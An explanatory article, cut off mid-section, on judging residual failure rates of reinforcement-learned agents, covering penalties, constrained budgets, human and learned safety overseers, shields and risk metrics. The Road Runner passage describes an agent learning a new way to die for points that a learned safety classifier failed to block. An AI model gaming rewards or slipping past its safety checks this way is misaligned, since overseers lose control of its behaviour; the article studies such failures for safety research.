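# Judging whether a reinforcement-learned agent is safe enough when failures are rare but not zero

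## What a residual failure rate is and why it needs judging

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Developers have used these methods to train superhuman Go players, control robots and fit large language models to human preferences.

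Some actions an agent tries during training cause harm, or would outside a simulator, for example when a car hits a pedestrian or a robot arm strikes someone nearby. Developers therefore add a signal that discourages such actions, which makes them rarer but seldom eliminates them. The residual failure rate is how often a trained agent still fails, per stated unit of operation, after training meant to prevent failure. Someone then has to decide whether to allow an agent with that rate into use.

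A few terms come first. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation to an end: a game, a taxi ride or, in an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the replies of both parties. (Some agents run without a natural end, and for those the usual yardstick is average reward per step.) If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

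$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

"Expected" here means averaged over everything random in the agent and its surroundings, so rare failures may barely change it. A loss of 1,000 points in one episode out of a million lowers the average by 0.001 points. If a training algorithm collects a few thousand episodes between adjustments, those episodes usually won't include the loss.

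### A price on harm, or a limit on it

Both of the usual remedies start from a second signal, the cost $c_t$, which records unsafe events separately from reward. In its simplest form it is 1 at a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The older remedy subtracts the cost from the reward, with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe event, and trains the agent on the difference:

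$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a release of simulated robot tasks for safety research, gives the example of a car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips earn enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. Suppose a shortcut earns the car 2 extra points and carries a collision probability $p$. With a fine of 100 points, the shortcut raises the car's expected score whenever $2 > 100p$, that is, whenever the collision risk is below 2%. A designer who picks 100 has therefore accepted a risk of up to 2% on every such shortcut, probably without knowing it. Raising the fine to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.2%, and no finite fine lowers it to zero. Even a fine large enough to make failure unprofitable may not eliminate it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues set penalties above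 the total an agent could earn in an episode, and their agents still failed at a low rate.

There is also no way to look up the right fine. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nothing maps a desired level of safety to a value of $\lambda$ that a designer could check before training. Too small a value produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a value may produce an agent that learns nothing. They propose fixing the outcome instead:

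$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

A decision problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The safety budget $d$ is the highest total cost per episode that the policy may incur on average, so a single episode may exceed $d$ without breaking the constraint. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same test to agents that learn only from recorded data, treating a policy as feasible if its expected total cost does not exceed the limit.

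In practice the two remedies share most of their machinery. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the common procedure, which treats $\lambda$ as adjustable. The algorithm trains the agent for a while on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, measures the average cost $J_c$, and then updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)$$

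where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ may not fall below zero. An agent over budget faces a higher penalty in the next round, and an agent under budget faces a lower one. Under suitable mathematical conditions there is a value of $\lambda$ at which the best policy for the penalised reward (or a random mixture of several such policies) also solves the constrained problem. So a designer can name the price of harm and discover the rate, or name the rate and let the algorithm discover the price. The second arrangement is easier to defend to a regulator, since the tolerated amount of harm is at least written down.

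The constraint is written as an average, though. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature, and notes that the constraint limits only the expected cost over many episodes, so individual excursions above the maximum are still allowed. If the limit is 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode passes, and so does one that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the hundredth.

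Setting $d$ to zero does not guarantee that the trained agent will never fail. Cost cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero would rule out any violation, but the agent may not reach that target. The algorithm has to learn from failures which actions are dangerous, and it can only estimate the average cost from a finite number of runs. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes learning complex skills without any failures as "likely impossible".

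Ray and colleagues also consider the objection that somebody has to write the cost function, and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They answer that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from one task to the next. This seems right, but it does not help with harm that the cost function omits. An agent can do such harm repeatedly and still have a measured failure rate of zero.

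### From a declared catastrophe to a rate

An evaluator has to define failure before counting failures. Saunders and colleagues, who had a person oversee agents learning Atari games, called an action catastrophic if the overseer deemed it unacceptable under any circumstances. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would count, but driving too slowly would not. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) instead declares a set of catastrophic states and proposes a bound on the probability of entering it. In both cases, the evaluator decides which outcomes are unacceptable, and each run is recorded as having a catastrophe or not. The choice can be quite arbitrary. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues made it a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.

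The count then needs a denominator. Exposure is the amount of operation over which an evaluator counts failures, in steps, episodes, hours, miles or agent runs, and the choice of unit changes how a rate sounds. Take an agent that fails with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one failure in an episode of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1 in 100,000 and $n$ = 1,000, this comes to 0.995%, so the simpler $n \times p$ = 1% is close enough. If the operator runs a million episodes a day, the same agent will fail in about 10,000 of them. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, 100,000 steps take under three hours, so a single copy running continuously fails about eight or nine times a day.

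An agent's failure rate can look much lower per frame than per episode. Saunders and colleagues found that a trained Pong agent attempted the forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames. They also reported this as about once in a hundred episodes, which implies that episodes last roughly a thousand frames. A reader who saw only the per-frame figure might well think the problem was solved.

Multiplying the per-step failure rate $p$ by the number of steps $n$ can overstate the share of episodes that contain a failure, but never understate it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) gives the general rule that the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in it, whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose our agent stays in a danger zone for ten steps whenever it enters one. The same 1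 in 100,000 per step then affects a tenth as many episodes, about 1,000 a day. Multiplication also overstates the share when episodes are very long. At 100,000 steps it gives 100%, while the exact formula for independent steps gives 63%. An evaluator converting a per-step rate to a per-episode rate should therefore know how long the episodes are and whether failures cluster.

### Failures while learning and failures afterwards

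A failure rate can describe an agent during training or after it. OpenAI's example of the first is a factory robot arm that starts out flailing at random, within reach of people, because it does not yet know what to do. The second rate describes the policy that goes into service once the developer has stopped updating it. If the agent learns entirely in a simulator, failures during training hurt nobody, and only the second rate matters for release. If it learns in the real world, both rates matter.

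Ray and colleagues therefore measure them separately. They report the average cost per episode for the policy at the end of training and the cost rate over the whole run, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives a cost per episode, which an evaluator can compare with the budget $d$. They acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide very high costs early in training. The cost rate is also a poor measure of the finished agent's safety, since the agent may be much safer than it was during training.

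The Pong agent shows how far the two can differ. With learning switched on, it attempted a catastrophe in 1.2% of episodes. When Saunders and colleagues switched learning off, the figure fell to 0.3%. When they also made the agent always take its most probable action, they saw no attempts. The agent had learned nothing new about danger between those measurements. The rate can also rise. In Road Runner, another of their games, an early version of the automatic safeguard kept deaths very low at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way of dying for points, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The low rate measured at 10 million frames would no longer have described the agent by the end of the run. Every rate measured on a system that keeps learning in service has this problem.

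Mathematical guarantees divide the same way. Wachi and colleagues mark whether each algorithm in their survey has a proof of safety during training, after convergence (once learning has settled), both or neither. Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the best-known methods for the budget formulation above, has neither, so the failure rate of agents trained with it has to be measured.

### What "98% fewer failures" leaves open

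After correcting some labels in the safeguard's training data, Saunders and colleagues reduced the death rate in Road Runner by 98%, from 0.005 per frame with no oversight to 0.0001. That is a good research result, but the agent still dies on average once every 10,000 frames. If deaths are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 frames is almost 10%.

A percentage reduction compares an agent with some other agent, usually a bad one, and drops the absolute rate on the way. The same 98% can mean very different things for an operator who runs a million episodes a day:

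| Episodes with a failure, before | After a 98% reduction | Failed episodes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% | 2 |

Even the right-hand column is not enough to decide whether to release the agent. That decision requires answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

Judging a failure rate requires knowing what it counts. Two hundred failures a day could be two hundred wrong button presses or two hundred injured pedestrians. A yes-or-no record doesn't distinguish a scratch from a death if the evaluator has declared both unacceptable, though other measures account for severity or are based only on the worst outcomes. The evaluator also needs to know the unit of exposure and whether the failures happened in training or in service.

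An agent that fails in 1% of episodes will get through 100 test episodes without a failure about 37% of the time. Passing a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and most agents need a much lower rate than that to be worth releasing.

*Does the test resemble use?* *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) defines the failure probability of a trained agent as

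$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a failure, $X$ is the starting situation, which the environment supplies at random, and $Z$ is the chance element in the run itself. The definition makes $p$ a property of the agent and the mix of situations together. Imagine a driving agent that fails on 10% of trips in fog and 0.01% of trips in clear weather. Tested where 1% of trips are foggy, it fails on about 0.11% of them. Moved to a city where 30% are foggy, the same frozen policy fails on about 3%. And a test can miss a situation entirely: *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* reports an agent that occasionally hit road boundaries it had not met in training.

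What failure rate is tolerable depends on how bad the failure is, how many people the agent will expose to it, what good the agent does, and how often the human or machine it replaces fails at the same job. No amount of testing can settle this question. Two evaluators can agree that an agent will cause 200 failures a day and still disagree about releasing it, if one compares that figure with the 10,000 a day before the agent was improved and the other with the 50 a day that human operators cause now.

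## Experiments on why penalised agents keep failing

Whether a failure rate measured today will hold next month depends on what causes the failures. A penalised agent may keep failing because its reward makes a small risk worth taking, or because its neural network has lost what it once learned about a danger. Many agents also choose their actions partly at random and occasionally choose a bad one. Conditions also change, and an agent then meets situations its training did not prepare it for. Distinguishing these causes matters because further training helps with some and makes others worse.

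### When the risk pays

Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points for a crash and gains 0.5 for taking a shortcut. The shortcut raises its expected score whenever it adds less than 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 to the probability of a crash. If a trip offers ten shortcuts that each add 0.0004, an agent that takes them all gains 5 points per trip, loses about 4 to crashes on average, and crashes on about 0.4% of trips. An operator who runs a million trips a day would see about 4,000 crashes, even though the agent had learned its reward perfectly. Longer training would not prevent these crashes, because it makes the agent better at finding shortcuts that raise its expected score.

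A larger penalty lowers this kind of failure rate, but choosing its size is difficult. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to recover faster from violations during training, lists the need for careful tuning among the drawbacks of penalty methods. Saunders and colleagues add that learning algorithms may perform poorly when one reward is far larger than all the others. A huge penalty is still useful as a test. If failures persist when the penalty for a catastrophe outweighs any possible gain, too small a penalty is probably not the main cause.

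### The Pong experiment

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment in 2017 that used small networks by current standards, but few later experiments separate the causes of these failures as cleanly. A person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocking every catastrophic action and substituting a safe one. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. For comparison, they trained agents that had the same human protection at the start but only a penalty for catastrophic actions afterwards.

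In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score any agent achieved, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe on purpose. The penalty could not be that large in Space Invaders, the third game, because the algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer, but their rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

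A small chance of a catastrophe could still have been worth taking, even at these prices. To find the cause in Pong, Saunders and colleagues therefore counted how often an agent under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe, while varying two things: whether the agent was still learning, and whether it drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. These are the attempts per episode, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) in brackets:

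| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With learning on, removing random choice raised the catastrophe rate from 0.012 to 0.079, a difference of almost four standard errors. This is evidence against random choice being the main cause, since removing it should then have lowered the rate. Switching off learning lowered the rate both with and without random choice. The penalty for a catastrophe was the same throughout, so an agent that took a risk because the expected reward outweighed the penalty would have kept taking it after learning stopped.

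That leaves catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier learning as it trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" here refers to how much is lost, not to harm.) Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action, which kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten after the agent had mastered the game. These swings may explain why the agent without randomness did worst while learning. Whenever the catastrophic action became the most probable, that agent would take it every time until an update corrected the network, whereas an agent with some randomness would sometimes do something else.

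Because of these swings, a frozen agent's failure rate also depends on when the developer froze it. A copy saved at a bad moment could have a failure rate much higher than 0.003 per episode, so testing one saved copy provides little evidence about a copy saved an hour later.

The entry "0 (0)" looks like proof of a perfect agent, and it isn't. The usual standard error of an observed proportion $\hat p$ over $n$ episodes is

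$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

which is zero whenever the tester sees no failures, whether $n$ is ten or ten million. If Saunders and colleagues used this formula, their other entries imply samples of a few hundred to a few thousand episodes. Even 3,000 episodes can easily miss an attempt that happens once in 3,000. (The section on confidence bounds works out which rates a clean test does exclude.) An agent with no randomness may also play almost the same game over and over, if the game itself is predictable, and then 3,000 episodes are worth far fewer independent trials.

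### Road Runner and the limits of a short test

In Road Runner the player runs from a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues counted losing a life on Level 1 as a catastrophe. The game's scoring rewards some of these deaths, because an agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on the harder Level 2. Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame for an agent with both the penalty and the Blocker, so the drop is not evidence that a penalty alone would do as much.

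The earlier Blocker that failed after 16 million frames had stopped the agent from using the known way of dying to gain points. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably did not prevent this because the position looked unlike the images in its training data.

An evaluator who tested this agent at 10 million frames would probably have concluded that the safeguard worked. Testing the same policy for longer would only have made the evaluator more confident, because the policy that later failed did not yet exist. The evaluator needed to test later policies or look for images that fooled the Blocker.

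Saunders and colleagues corrected the labels in 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate to a twentieth of the rate with the faulty version. In Pong, where the forbidden zone always looks much the same, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers applied it to an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. How well a learned safeguard works seems to depend heavily on how varied the dangers are.

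The Blocker also depends on having enough examples of danger, and a safe agent produces few. In Pong, it needed 120 labelled catastrophes. An untrained agent produced one in every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation the person finished labelling in about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would produce one in about 100,000, and the labelling would take 110 days.

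A player could avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a similar blocker on five simulated movement tasks, and only one allowed such a late escape. In that task, a puck could stop at once before a forbidden area. In a second version, the puck needed about a dozen steps to brake, and the blocker could not reliably save the agent there or in the other three tasks. Their own method uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead before each action. It cut catastrophes in all five tasks, but they describe the result as "almost" zero even in the puck tasks, which were the simplest.

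### Why networks forget, and intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016) how forgetting can keep a failure rate above zero indefinitely. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking each action $a$ in a situation $s$, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm trains the network on samples from a store of past experience. As the agent gets safer, crashes become a smaller share of the store, until nothing stops the estimates from drifting back towards the dangerous action. The agent then crashes again, which refills the store with crashes.

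Suppose the store holds the last million steps. An agent that crashes once in 100,000 steps will have about ten crashes in the store, while one that crashes once in ten million steps will have none about 90% of the time. The failure rate should settle where new crashes arrive just fast enough to replace those the store discards. This matches what Lipton and colleagues saw in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. Their DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes, even though a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

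They also built a game, Adventure Seeker, to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 plus some noise, and earns more the higher it stands. It falls off if it passes either end. The solution is to move right when the player is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into one that always moved right.

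Their remedy is a second network $F$, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones in the episode as safe. It keeps these files for good and trains $F$ on equal numbers from each, so danger never fades from the fear model's training data. The prediction then enters the target towards which the algorithm adjusts $Q(s,a)$:

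$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\lambda$ the strength of the fear. For simplicity, the target leaves out any discount on later rewards. The ordinary target is the same without the last term. That term penalises the agent for approaching danger, even if it has not crashed for a long time.

A permanent penalty for approaching danger might ruin a good policy, and Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the best ordinary policy $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone. With an accurate fear model, the best policy $\tilde\pi$ under the modified reward satisfies

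$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step when $\lambda$ = 0.5, their setting for the Atari games, but could reach 0.4 per step when $\lambda$ = 40, their setting for Adventure Seeker. The theorem limits how much reward the agent gives up, but not how often it fails.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Results varied more on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model brought more reward and fewer catastrophes. In Freeway, where an ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, the agent with a fear model learned to cross the road. In Seaquest, it earned much more reward but died about as often as an agent without one. Lipton and colleagues suspect that Seaquest gives agents a strong incentive to trade lives for points. If so, agents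 keep dying there because risking lives earns more reward, and a better memory for danger would not prevent it.

One of their side experiments does not fit easily with the simplest account of forgetting. Training the ordinary DQN more often on stored catastrophes did not improve it. So it may not be enough to keep showing a network the crash itself, without the situations that lead up to it. Xu and colleagues do attribute part of their blocker's advantage over an ordinary agent to storing safe and unsafe experience separately. The ordinary agent's catastrophes kept accumulating after its performance had settled. But the agents differed in other ways too, including the blocker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate storage.

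Training an agent for safety does not necessarily make it forget less. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trained agents under a series of different conditions. Agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) forgot more than agents trained with a technique that protects earlier learning, but the second group ignored safety in pursuit of reward. Combining the two methods reduced forgetting, but the combined method aimed to keep safety violations few rather than to forbid them.

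### A critic that exaggerates danger

Another approach is to accept that the agent's estimates of danger will be wrong and bias them towards overestimating it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a network, the safety critic, to predict the probability that an action leads to failure, with an extra term that raises the predictions for actions the agent is likely to take. Before acting, the agent draws a candidate action from its policy and checks whether the predicted risk is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no candidate passes, it takes the least risky one, even though the critic rates that action as too dangerous.

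The theory gives an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + S - O + U, \qquad U = \frac{\gamma\, m \sqrt{2k}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The designer chooses the limit $\chi$. $S$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $O$ is a deduction that grows with the critic's overestimate of danger. $U$ accounts for the change in the policy and depends on three quantities: $k$, which limits how far one update may move the policy; $m$, which measures how much riskier or safer the new policy's actions can be than the old policy's; and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that sets the weight of later events. With the common settings $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $k$ = 0.01, $U$ is about 1,400 times $m$. The bound then exceeds 1, and so places no limit on a probability, unless $m$ is below about 0.0007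 or $O$ is large enough to cancel $U$. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why caution and small updates help than as a figure to give a regulator.

The experiments covered five simulated robot tasks. A point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it and, in another task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The researchers set $\chi$ to 0.03 and ran each method with four random seeds. They compared their method with CPO, an unconstrained agent, that same agent with a penalty of 10 per failure, and an agent with a different kind of safety critic. Their method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance.

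That 50% refers to failures during training. CPO and the rival safety critic also came close to zero failures per episode in the end, and the conservative critic mainly got there sooner. That speed matters much more for a robot that learns in a real building than for one that learns in simulation. A limit of 0.03 would allow 30,000 failures in a million episodes. When the researchers set the limit to zero, they still saw "quite a few failures", which they attributed mainly to errors in the critic early in training.

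A further theorem shows that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps if the designer tightens the limit on a suitable schedule. The average failure rate then falls, but slowly, because cutting the guaranteed maximum rate by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps.

### The floor under newer methods

More recent algorithms have not removed the residual rate. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared 11 methods on seven simulated tasks with the safety budget set to zero, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds. Their main safety measure was the share of episodes without a single violation. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must obey a speed limit, several methods reached 100% after rounding. Two harder tasks, in which a simple "point" robot or a car must reach goals among hazards, gave these results for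 four of the methods:

| Method | Point: violation-free episodes | Point: reward | Car: violation-free episodes | Car: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 15% | 6.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 66% | 2.1 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 82% | −0.89 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 89% | −2.1 |

The safest agents violated the constraint in more than a tenth of episodes, and their negative rewards show that they were hardly doing the task. SB-TRPO, the method that Wagner and colleagues propose, did useful work and failed in about a third of episodes. In theory, an idealised version of it reaches zero cost in any finite problem that has a zero-cost policy. The measured results come from training episodes, in which agents still vary their actions at random, so a frozen agent without randomness may behave differently. SB-TRPO's 100% safety figure on Hopper Velocity is rounded, since its average cost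 of 0.00028 per episode means that some violations occurred.

Even the methods built to stay within the constraint fell short, so Wagner and colleagues suspect causes common to all of them, particularly that unsafe events are rare and that each update relies on a limited sample. A rough calculation supports this. Their agents collected 20,000 steps per update, which is 20 episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that fails in one episode in 1,000 would have no failures in the sample for 98% of updates. Without failures in the sample, SB-TRPO cannot estimate how to reduce cost and optimises reward alone, so the policy can become less safe until failures reappear. The algorithm may never have had enough evidence to learn the danger properly, although the result resembles forgetting.

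A zero budget causes a separate problem for methods that adjust the penalty during training. No agent can come in under a budget of zero, so the penalty can only rise. If it starts too low, the agent may be unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay too cautious permanently. A positive budget allows the penalty to fall again, but when Wagner and colleagues gave the other methods a budget of 15, agents on the easier tasks used it up and earned little extra reward.

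*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) states that agents that learn safety from their own violations can commit more violations during training and need much more practice before their behaviour settles. In its experiments, methods that started from a controller already known to be safe tended to do better when training was limited.

### Zero violations, if the model is right

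Researchers on provably safe reinforcement learning argue that developers should not rely on a penalty at all when failure is disastrous. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that check every action before the agent executes it. A safety function uses a model of the system to calculate every state the action could lead to, and approves the action only if a safe course remains from each of them. The method can replace a rejected action with a safe one, move it to the nearest safe one, or offer the agent only approved actions. If the system starts in a safe state and an approved action is always available, it stays safe by induction, however forgetful or random the agent is.

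Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. Ordinary agents still violated the safety conditions after their performance had settled, while the provably safe agents never did. This is an advance on everything above, though the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded range that the safety function assumed. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it does not measure how often gusts outside that range will hit an actual drone.

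The assumptions are substantial. The model must cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do, and the sensors must report the state correctly within known error limits. Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can let unsafe actions through. They also note that practical definitions of safety often exclude collisions that other parties make unavoidable, so a driverless car could crash without counting as unsafe. The amount of computation also grows quickly. One well-known technique becomes infeasible above four state variables, and the simulated drone has six.

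Other guarantees of zero violations have similar conditions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an algorithm commits no violations after an initial estimation phase, during which its policies may be unsafe. The whole result holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$, so if the designer sets $\delta$ to 0.05, up to one training run in 20 may fall outside the guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its algorithm always has a safe policy to choose from if an assumption about the problem holds and a favourable event occurs, which is likely but not certain.

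An operator with such a safeguard should still want to know how the agent would behave without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests comparing the action that the policy proposes with the action that the system executes:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert}{\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value in service means that the agent has not learned the constraints and leans on the safeguard. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action on 1% of steps and the safeguard wrongly approves one unsafe action in 10,000. If the two errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in a million steps. They may well not be independent, since the unusual conditions that make the safeguard's model wrong are also conditions in which a trained agent is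 more likely to propose something dangerous.

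## Metrics for the frequency and severity of failures

Suppose two driving agents each make 1,000 trips, and a full trip takes 1,000 steps. Agent A scrapes the kerb once on every trip, with a severity of 1. Agent B drives 999 trips without incident and has a serious collision on the remaining one, with a severity of 1,000. Suppose also, for now, that these frequencies are the agents' true rates. Most passengers would presumably choose A, but the two agents score equally on some standard metrics, and B scores better on others.

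### Expected cost and the effect of discounting

The safety budget limits the expected cumulative cost $J_C = \mathbb{E}[C]$, where $C = \sum_t c_t$ is the total cost of an episode. Both agents have an expected cost of 1, so both meet a budget of 1, and the budget doesn't distinguish A from B. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against their worst outcomes, calls this weakness of averages "risk-masking". Adjusting the penalty during training doesn't solve the problem because, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the adjustment depends only on the gap between the mean cost and the budget. The algorithm would therefore change the penalty equally for both agents.

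The mean does place some limit on catastrophes. Because cost cannot be negative,

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}$$

An agent with a mean cost of 1 can therefore incur a cost of 1,000 on at most one trip in 1,000, and B is exactly at that limit. But to guarantee at most one such collision in a million trips, the evaluator would need a budget of 0.001, which is so strict that it would also exclude an otherwise perfect agent that scraped the kerb on one trip in 500.

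Many algorithms use a discounted version of the expected cost:

$$J_C^\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

With the common setting $\gamma$ = 0.99, an event at step 500, which is 50 seconds into the trip at ten steps a second, has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.66%. If B's collision happens at that step, it adds 6.6 to the discounted total instead of 1,000, and B's mean falls to 0.0066. If A scrapes the kerb at the start of each trip, its mean is still 1, so B now looks about 150 times safer than A.

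Discounting keeps the total cost finite for an agent that runs without end, and it also makes sense if $\gamma$ is the probability that the process continues for another step. But it gives less weight to later failures, even though a pedestrian hit late in a trip is hurt just as badly as one hit early. Tetteh and Fleming note that the software they tested trains on discounted costs, whereas their evaluation adds up the undiscounted ones. A discounted cost within the budget during training is therefore weak evidence that the actual total is within it. The weight given to late failures also depends heavily on the exact value of $\gamma$, and at $\gamma$ = 0.999 a collision about 500 steps into a trip keeps 61% of its weight.

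### Counting failures and weighing them

An evaluator can instead ask how often an episode exceeds its budget:

$$P(C > d)$$

*BCPPO* (2026), which presents another training method for limiting the worst outcomes, reports the complement under the name "safety rate", the share of episodes that stay within the limit. For our two agents the result depends entirely on the budget:

| Budget per trip | A: trips over budget | B: trips over budget |
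|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

This metric doesn't measure how far an episode goes over budget. With a budget of 1, B would get the same 0.1% whether its collision had a cost of 2 or 1,000,000. If a developer also trains the agent on this metric, the agent gets no further penalty for causing more harm once it has exceeded its budget.

The residual failure rate, the number of failures divided by the exposure, ignores severity. If agent A has 1,000 scrapes in a million steps and agent B has one collision in about a million, B looks 1,000 times safer. The rate also depends on what counts as one failure. If B never collides but speeds for an entire trip of 1,000 steps, an evaluator who counts unsafe steps finds 1,000 failures for each agent, while one who counts each unbroken incident as a single failure finds 1,000 for A and one for B.

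Weighting each failure by its severity brings the collision back into view:

$$H = \frac{1}{\text{exposure}} \sum_k w_k n_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of failures in severity class $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that class. With weights of 1 for a scrape and 1,000 for a collision, A and B are equal again, because these weights are the original costs. With a collision weight of 100, A does ten times as much harm as B, and with a weight of 10,000, A does a tenth as much. Choosing the weight means judging how many scraped kerbs are as bad as one collision, which driving records can't settle. If evaluators publish the count for each class, as road-crash statistics do for injury severity, readers can apply their own weights.

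### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

A share $u$ of episodes have a cost of at most $F_C^{-1}(u)$. In practice, an evaluator sorts the episodes by cost and averages the worst ones. For 1,000 trips, the worst 1% is ten trips. For A, each of these had a cost of 1, so the CVaR is 1. For B, one had a cost of 1,000 and the other nine had a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 100.

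The size of the fraction matters:

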